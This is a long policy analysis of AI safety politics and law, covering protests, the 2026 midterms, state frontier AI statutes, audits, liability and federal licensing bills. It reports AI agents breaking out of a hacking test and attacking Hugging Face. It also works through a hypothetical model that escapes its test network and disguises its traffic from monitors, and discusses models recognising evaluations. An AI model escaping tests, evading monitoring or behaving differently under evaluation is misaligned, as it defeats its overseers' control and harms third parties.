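Protests can also backfire. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violent protests of April 1968, and found that they pushed white voters towards the Republicans. It also found that counties near nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s moved towards the Democrats by about two percentage points.

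Researchers tend to study famous movements, though, which are not typical. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined fourteen American protest movements from 2017 to 2022 in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024). Thirteen had no measurable effect on opinion or voting. The exception was the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd, which were among the largest in the country's history.

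AI protests are tiny by comparison. On 28 February 2026, a coalition that included PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. It wanted binding citizens' assemblies on AI and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). A participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) said thousands attended. PauseAI put the number at about 300, which is more believable because organisers seldom undercount. The march was still the largest protest so far that dealt only with the risks of AI.

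The Tea Party study provides very little evidence about what a march like this can do. It measured the effect of larger crowds at rallies that were already part of a national event, with hundreds of thousands of people, friendly television coverage and a major party eager for their votes. The protesters also lived in the districts of the legislators they wanted to influence. Three hundred people in London have none of these advantages, and the companies they most want to restrain are mainly subject to American law.

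Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads with small numbers of people, is a closer comparison. Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab surveyed people before and after the group disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so other news could explain the change. A legal march also gets much less coverage than a blocked motorway.

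PauseAI's British branch says its protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months. At that rate, it would take nearly seven years to grow from 300 protesters to the march of a million people it imagines. The group doesn't expect steady growth to be enough, and one of its plans relies on an AI disaster to draw large crowds.

A small protest may be better at embarrassing a company than at changing votes. In 2025 PauseAI criticised Google DeepMind for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the British government's AI Security Institute access to it, and more than 60 politicians signed its letter. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. It might have done so anyway, but such a campaign needs only a broken promise and some press coverage, so its small size matters less.

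### The midterms of November 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and gained six governorships for a total of 30. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

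The poll doesn't fully support Lau and colleagues' view that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. It asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of extinction could give the same answer. The answers also don't show which policy voters wanted or whether the issue changed their vote. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so Democrats would probably have gained some even if nobody had mentioned AI.

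The evidence that people act on their views is much stronger for data centres. By the spring of 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against them, and a petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to end one project in a small Pennsylvania town. In November voters passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. A ballot measure is better evidence than an exit poll because voters choose a particular rule, which then takes effect.

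Congress has also moved faster on the energy costs of data centres than on frontier AI safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would, among other things, protect households from those costs. No bill on frontier AI safety had got that far. This is roughly what one would expect if legislators respond to the concerns voters have shown them.

Opposition to data centres overlaps with concern about existential risk. Limiting data centres restricts the computing power that developers need to train and run AI, although companies might build elsewhere. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. Some campaigners hope to turn opposition to data centres into support for AI safety laws. They point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out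 of public anger over the suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell and ended up covering far more than the harm that prompted it. The precedent is encouraging, but that law regulates the same platforms that caused the anger, whereas auditing a frontier model would not protect the water supply of people living near a data centre.

Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation put money into the election. Leading the Future, the committee that wants light federal rules, raised about $125 million. Its main rival, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic and supports candidates of either party who favour regulation. The Contentious Politics of AI Network describes this as a split within the AI industry, with billionaires on both sides.

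Wins and losses are a poor measure of a committee's influence, because a committee can choose to support candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that served as a model for Leading the Future, backed winners in the great majority of its 2024 races, many of them in safe seats. Its advertisements often didn't mention cryptocurrency. Winning with such advertisements shows legislators that the industry can hurt them, but not what voters think of it.

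The same caution applies to the successes of safety advocates. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. Abdul El-Sayed, who has proposed banning both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, won a Senate seat in Michigan, which is much more competitive. His victory shows that a candidate can hold such views and still win a close state in a good year for his party. These victories matter more because they give Congress members who have their own AI policies and whom advocates will not need to persuade from the beginning.

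### A break-in and a policy window

A crisis can make a proposal politically possible even when the same people stay in office. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained this in terms of three streams that usually run separately: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or political conditions change. The window usually closes soon, so somebody has to connect a prepared proposal to the problem while politicians are willing to act.

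In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. The agents broke out of the test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Until then, loss of control had been debated mostly as a future risk, but officials now had a real case in which a company had been attacked.

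Several proposals were already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, already included incident reports, audits and emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model. Before the summer, Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to pause data centre construction. Senator Mark Warner published a long framework for AI policy in July, but it covers everything from workers to chips, so it must have been in preparation for some time. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the leading AI companies also began before OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

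Some of the steps that followed were plainly responses. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The AI Kill Switch Act came next, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence. That bill had several possible causes, including Sanders's earlier views and the approaching election.

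OpenAI's statements also changed, but its call for mandatory national rules in September 2026 was in line with its earlier position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency in May 2023. The company's endorsement of parts of the FRONTIER Act was newer and more specific. The breach probably made it harder for OpenAI to oppose such a bill.

On Kingdon's account, the policy window opened in July, but political conditions were unfavorable. Members of Congress were about to campaign, and the president preferred voluntary commitments. No federal law on frontier AI had followed by December. The election then improved conditions in Congress without changing them in the White House.

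### Who explains a warning shot

Many advocates argue that a warning shot changes policy only if somebody has prepared people to interpret it. Thomas Birkland's study of disasters, *After Disaster* (1997), supports this view. He found that an organised community of scientists and officials used each earthquake to press for better policy. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and their political effects were weaker despite the enormous damage they did.

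The bills that followed the Hugging Face breach show that the policy response to an incident depends on how legislators interpret it. Two of the bills fit the view that the breach was a security failure. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for how organisations use agents securely, and a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents. The breach can also be seen as a sign that companies are losing control of systems that will soon be much more capable, a view that leads to shutdown powers or a ban. Legislators did not have to take this second view, and were more likely to consider it if they had already heard the argument for it.

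A prepared community makes a useful response to a crisis more likely, but it still has to act before attention fades. Specialists had warned of a pandemic for decades before COVID-19 and had explanations and proposals ready. Governments did eventually adopt a Pandemic Agreement, but much of the will to spend money on prevention disappeared as life returned to normal.

Congress has begun to prepare for AI incidents. In November a cross-party group in the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues write that it will investigate the causes when AI systems malfunction or come under attack, and advise Congress on how to respond. If it works, legislators will get an explanation of the next incident from colleagues they know instead of relying on the company responsible.

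### The danger of becoming one party's cause

A common objection to public campaigns is that they will make AI safety partisan. Climate policy became partisan in the United States, and new administrations have since often reversed it. This matters in the new Congress because Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end a Senate debate. To override a presidential veto if every member voted, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republicans in the House.

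There are some signs of a split between the parties. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote it with the Republican Obernolte, was reworking it and might proceed without him. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. However, the new caucus has a Republican co-chair, and Hawley, also a Republican, is among the senators most hostile to the AI companies.

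In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues more broadly against mass campaigning. The essay dates from shortly before two leaders of MIRI published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. He expects a popular movement to drift towards causes with wider appeal, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies. Useful safety policies change as the technology changes, and a movement cannot easily get its members to support new demands every year. He also fears that opponents will call public support artificial once they can trace it to professional organisers. He thinks the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

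Events since then support Leicht's prediction about drift. The most powerful popular campaign of 2026 was about data centres, and safety groups did not create it. An organiser in Australia estimates that about half the people who join PauseAI there care much more about other harms than about extinction. One person at the London march complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. There is less evidence that legislators now dismiss public concern as artificial, but AI safety protests have stayed so small that this part of the prediction has hardly been tested.

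The usual reply is that the public will become angry about AI whether or not safety groups organise, so the only choice is whether the resulting movement has some concern for catastrophe. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the climate movement with uniting very different groups by connecting immediate harms such as traffic pollution to the long-term danger. But climate change is also the standard example of an issue that became partisan, so anyone who copies the movement's methods risks the same result. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or the young. This seems a sensible way to limit the risk, although it leaves open who would campaign about extinction.

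### Alarm without a proposal

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects that raising the alarm about AI without a concrete proposal can speed up the race. Saying that a technology could destroy the world also implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Listeners who don't hear of a workable way to stop it may conclude that their best option is to build it first.

Warnings about advanced AI have encouraged people to build it before. Elon Musk publicly recommended a book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, and the next year he helped found OpenAI, partly because he distrusted Google's control of DeepMind. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he got many people interested in it and helped DeepMind find funding. Altman may have wanted to provoke a critic, but his account of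 the early years is plausible. The members of Congress who take AGI seriously because they want to beat China to it have reacted in the same way.

The objection is weaker for companies now than it was ten years ago, because they already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and will not learn from one more warning that it is valuable. It still applies to governments, which have much more money and could turn a commercial race into a military one. A minister who learns of the danger and the opportunity in the same meeting may decide to fund a national project.

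Campaigners can answer Ngo by pairing their warnings with a proposal, as ControlAI does with its draft bills and MIRI with its draft treaty. This gives frightened legislators an alternative to acting hastily. It works only if they find the proposal credible, and they may not find a treaty credible if China seems unlikely to sign it. A modest law that one country can pass alone is more credible, but it offers less protection from the danger campaigners are warning about.

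## Disclosure, incident reports, audits and liability

A modest law can leave developers free to build and release what they like but require them to publish their safety plans, report accidents, let outsiders inspect their records or pay for the damage they cause. Supporters expect each duty to change somebody's decision. For example, a developer might fix a fault it would otherwise have ignored, or a legislature might learn enough to write a stricter law. Three American states and the European Union have imposed some of these duties on frontier developers.

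### Who has to obey

The American laws all build on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

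New York adopted the same definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists New York's much shorter deadline for reporting incidents among the main remaining differences. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, goes further by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

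In September 2026 California enacted two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for qualified auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from checking whether AI companies comply with state law (official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. It presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

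| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Same framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the state | 1 January 2027 |
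| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Same framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers; undergo an annual independent audit | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | Meet the state's criteria for expertise and independence; report to the state each year | State must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 |
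| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law | Register with the state; meet standards of independence | 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; keep the model secure | 2 August 2025, but 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

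The EU's duty to mitigate risks is the most demanding in the table because European regulators can object that a developer's safeguards are too weak. An American developer only has to describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then do what it described.

### Published plans

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what to do if it could. SB 53 requires the plan to cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards, protection against theft of the model, and the dangers of using a model inside the company before releasing it. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

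These documents are meant to influence release decisions. Suppose a manager wants to skip a test to meet a launch date. Without the law, the company could quietly drop the test. Under SB 53, it must either break the law by violating its own framework or change the framework and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Journalists, investors and rivals can then ask why it dropped the test.

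However, the legislature set no minimum standard for what a framework has to promise. A developer can choose a high danger threshold or raise it later. The law punishes developers for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones, so their lawyers have a reason to recommend vague wording. A developer may also redact whatever it thinks would reveal trade secrets or endanger security, although it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

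Disclosure tends to work best when the people who read it bear the risk and can go elsewhere. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and found no convincing effect on illness. AI is a harder case because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. A customer who reads that a model might help someone build a weapon may still want it for writing software.

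### Whistleblowers

Published plans also depend on the honesty of the company that writes them. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but somebody has to notice them, and that person will often be an employee. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied more than 200 corporate frauds in the United States for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) and found that employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors.

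California and Illinois protect employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report each month on the investigation. The company's officers and directors must hear about such reports every quarter, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know. California also made it easier for employees to win a case. Once they show that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

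The new protections cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on general whistleblower law. The new protections also don't cover warnings to the press or the public, although Jacob Coxon's public resignation seems to have influenced legislators more than any confidential report so far. New York's rewritten act has no whistleblower section, according to the list of contents in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

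### Learning from accidents

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. The American government then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976, so that airlines could learn from each other's near misses.

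Incident reporting for AI rests on similar reasoning. A developer that finds its model deceiving its monitors tells the state. Officials can then ask whether other developers have the same problem, and legislators get evidence that the danger is real. The developer may also act more carefully if it knows it cannot keep an accident secret.

The state laws only partly reproduce what made the aviation system useful. They let officials share reports with other parts of government, but don't set up a channel for warning other developers. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the yearly summaries that each state will publish must be anonymous and aggregated. This secrecy makes companies more willing to report candidly. It also weakens the argument that reporting laws will help the public hear about warning shots, because the public may learn only how many incidents occurred.

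The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A near miss counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. That exclusion is sensible, because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests, but a developer can use it to argue that it need not report an alarming result.

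### Who audits the developer

Illinois tries to answer Green-Lowe's complaint that companies can limit what evaluators see in voluntary evaluations. From 2028, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

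The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the disclosure law and its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. An audit can reveal a skipped test or a safety team without real authority. The law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe, so a developer could follow a weak framework and still pass. Even the state's copy of the report may contain redactions, according to the version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage.

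The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, which can make audits much less honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on audits of several hundred polluting factories. Under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. The true figure was 59 per cent. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

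Illinois has adopted none of these three reforms. An auditor with few possible clients has a reason to keep each of them happy. California's new laws may help a little, since SB 813 requires the state to set up procedures for withdrawing an auditor's designation and AB 1405 lets people report an auditor's misconduct. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit on pollution and an instrument to measure it. No comparable limit exists for the chance that a model will escape human control, and nobody knows how to measure that chance reliably.

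The shortage of qualified auditors is another reason for delay. *SB 53*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, describes a requirement for annual audits that would have started only in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The bill passed without this requirement.

### A model that escapes its test

Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer tests how well an unreleased model can hack. The model finds a flaw in the sealed test network, disguises its traffic so that the developer's monitoring software misses it, and breaks into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt. The developer's staff discover the break-in on a Monday morning.

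The developer must first decide whether the event is a critical safety incident under the state laws. It caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it can qualify only as deception. The model deceived its developer, and the exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. The developer must still judge whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model had gotten out through an unsecured route without hiding anything, the developer might not have to report it.

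If the event qualifies, the developer must report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it happened, which in this case means by Thursday morning. California allows 15 days. If the model had hacked into a hospital and put patients in immediate danger, all three states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

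The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The EU reporting duty may not cover a model that the company has never offered to European customers.

Over the following months, the developer must send all three states its regular, normally quarterly, summary of the risks from using its models internally. If it rewrites its framework because of the escape, it has 30 days to publish the changes. If it goes on to release the model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk in a public report. The next annual audit in Illinois should examine whether the developer followed its own procedures for handling incidents. The developer would also have to send the EU a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

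None of the state laws would directly order the developer to repair the flaw, stop training the model or delay its release, so it would have to do these things only if its own framework promised them. The practical effect would depend on what officials do with the developer's report, which may be only a few sentences long. The state laws require little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

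### Making developers pay

The company whose servers the model attacked could sue for its losses. The prospect of such lawsuits is meant to influence developers' decisions before anyone is harmed. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. The government does not have to know which safeguard is best. Green-Lowe favours liability alongside regulation because a company will always know things about its models that regulators don't.

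Liability works well when the company can pay for the damage it causes. In a catastrophe, the company can lose no more than its total assets, even if the damage is far greater. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that someone who could not pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its model could cause a disaster costing $50 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of the disaster by one in ten thousand is worth $5 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer, which can lose no more than its $500 billion. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, society should want it, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer no financial reason to buy it. In general, the developer's share of the benefit is its wealth divided by the total harm, which here is 1 per cent.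 If the disaster is extinction, no court will be left to award damages. The people who run the company would die too, but they face that prospect with or without a liability law.

Requiring insurance is a partial remedy. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. After the rule took effect, small producers did less environmental damage and produced less. Insurers can estimate the cost of a leaking well from thousands of earlier leaks, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes, and none could pay out $50 trillion.

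In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay more for smaller accidents. When an accident shows that a developer risked an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. In the example above, the developer would pay for the hacked servers and also for the risk that its carelessness would cause something much worse. This is the most promising answer to Shavell's problem, because the developer pays while it still exists. However, it works only if a small accident comes before the large one. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation.

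Green-Lowe's model bill addresses the risk that a developer will avoid payment by leaving the riskiest work to a small partner with few assets, which would go bankrupt if anything went wrong. The bill would make everyone who contributed to a catastrophe liable for all of the damage, so victims could collect from whichever company had money. The federal government could sue on behalf of the public, and private groups could sue once their tangible losses reached $1 billion. These clauses would make more money available for compensation, but even the whole industry could not pay for the worst outcomes.

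The enacted state laws add very little liability. Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the disclosure rules, and the Illinois act expressly gives private citizens no new right to do so. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and a victim's lawyer could use a developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness. Under SB 813, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant in such a case but not conclusive. An early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, so passing an audit could have reduced their incentive to be careful. From 9 December 2026, revised EU rules treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove negligence. The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, also has a liability clause.

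### Have developers behaved differently?

There is little evidence so far of the laws' effects, because California's has applied for less than a year and the other two states' laws have not started to apply. The major developers published frameworks before any law required them to, as the California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is not evidence that the law had an effect.

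Companies that lagged behind provide better evidence of the law's effect. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the customary safety report. It published one in August, the month the EU's duties began, along with a new risk management framework. The timing suggests that the law influenced xAI, but researchers at rival companies had also publicly criticised the omission, and xAI had promised a framework months earlier.

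Under SB 53, critics can now argue that a company has broken the law by not following its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows that a published framework gives outsiders specific commitments to hold a company to, but that whether the company has kept them can depend on how they are worded.

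Companies' safety practices remain poor by outside standards. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades developers' risk management, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice its competitors already use would score 59 per cent. If publication alone put strong pressure on companies to copy the best practices, the gap between those scores would probably be smaller. However, the grades depend on SaferAI's own criteria, and the laws have had little time to work.

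Incident reports may soon provide better evidence, as California's first anonymized summary of them is due on 1 January 2027. A high number could mean more accidents or more honest reporting, but a number close to zero after the events of 2026 would suggest that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

### False assurance

Critics fear that these laws will make AI look safer than it is. A reader who sees a published framework, a list of tests and an auditor's signature may conclude that experts have found the model safe, even if they found only that the company followed a plan that nobody knows to be adequate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages, and many investors would have been more careful without any ratings.

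Dickens's worry that a dangerous AI could fool safety tests has some experimental support. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. If a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, publishing the result would mislead people about the model's safety, and an auditor who confirmed that the developer had run the test correctly would make the misleading result more convincing.

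Supporters reply that these duties build the knowledge and staff that governments would need for stronger rules, even if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. New York is creating an office for frontier AI within its financial regulator. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to file a statement with that office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. California will review each year whether its definitions still cover the right companies, and New York and Illinois have told officials to recommend changes to their laws.

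The reply is convincing for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which mostly reveal problems. It is weaker for frameworks and audits, because they also reassure people. Legislators could reduce the danger by making auditors state plainly what they could not establish, as financial auditors do when they cannot verify a company's accounts. Illinois comes close by requiring auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but readers must still work out what is missing.

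It is less clear whether modest laws grow into stricter ones. Illinois took California's definitions and added the audit that California had dropped, and two months later California passed its own laws on auditors. Supporters hope for this sequence. New York's RAISE Act became less strict instead. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced that prohibition with disclosure requirements.

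## Approval before release, halting orders and bans

Since New York dropped its prohibition, no state law on frontier AI forbids a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Several bills in Congress and one in the British Parliament would do more than require disclosure. Some rely on licensing, which requires a developer to get the government's approval before releasing a model. Others would let officials issue a halting order, which legally stops a developer from training, using or releasing a model. A few would limit how fast AI may improve, keep people in charge of AI research, or ban superintelligence.

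Licensing and halting orders differ most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. A licensing regulator can withhold approval until the developer persuades it that the model is safe. If the law provides only for halting orders, the developer may go ahead until an official makes a case against the model, so a model whose safety is uncertain can be released. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will escape human control, so many decisions would depend on which side has to prove its case.

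### Seven proposals and where they stand

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three American proposals as serious: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Neither house of Congress had voted on any of the proposals by early December 2026.

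| Proposal | What it could stop | Who decides | Does it reach internal use? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Yes, in the July text | July bill in a House committee; Lori Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model without prior approval | New Commerce regulator, relying on independent verifiers | The licence applies at release | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
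| SAFE AI Act | Models that fail federal standards; growth that is too fast | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system involved in a serious incident | Department of Homeland Security | No | In a House committee since 23 July |
| Anthropic's draft | A model likely to cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage soon | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Yes | Private draft, which Anthropic says it will revise |
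| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI until rules exist | Congress, through the ban, and a new federal department | Yes | In both houses since September |
| UK bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | Parliament, through the ban | Yes | Private member's bill, introduced on 8 September |

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September, which is the best date for the bill. Crowell & Moring confirm that they introduced it in both houses that month. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) dates the introduction to 3 September, but that day's release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation",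 and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not out. On 16 September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that nobody had formally introduced. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

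Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, after releasing a discussion draft of a larger package in June, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan's revision had no published text by 26 November, only a summary of its sections.

### Licensing

Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, is the plainest licensing scheme of the seven. An independent organisation would evaluate a developer's finished model, and the developer could not release it without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff uses the race argument to justify a binding rule. He told a technology summit in October that profit and a collective action problem make self-policing inadequate, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing,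 Calls for Federal Oversight*.

In 2025, before the incidents of 2026, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

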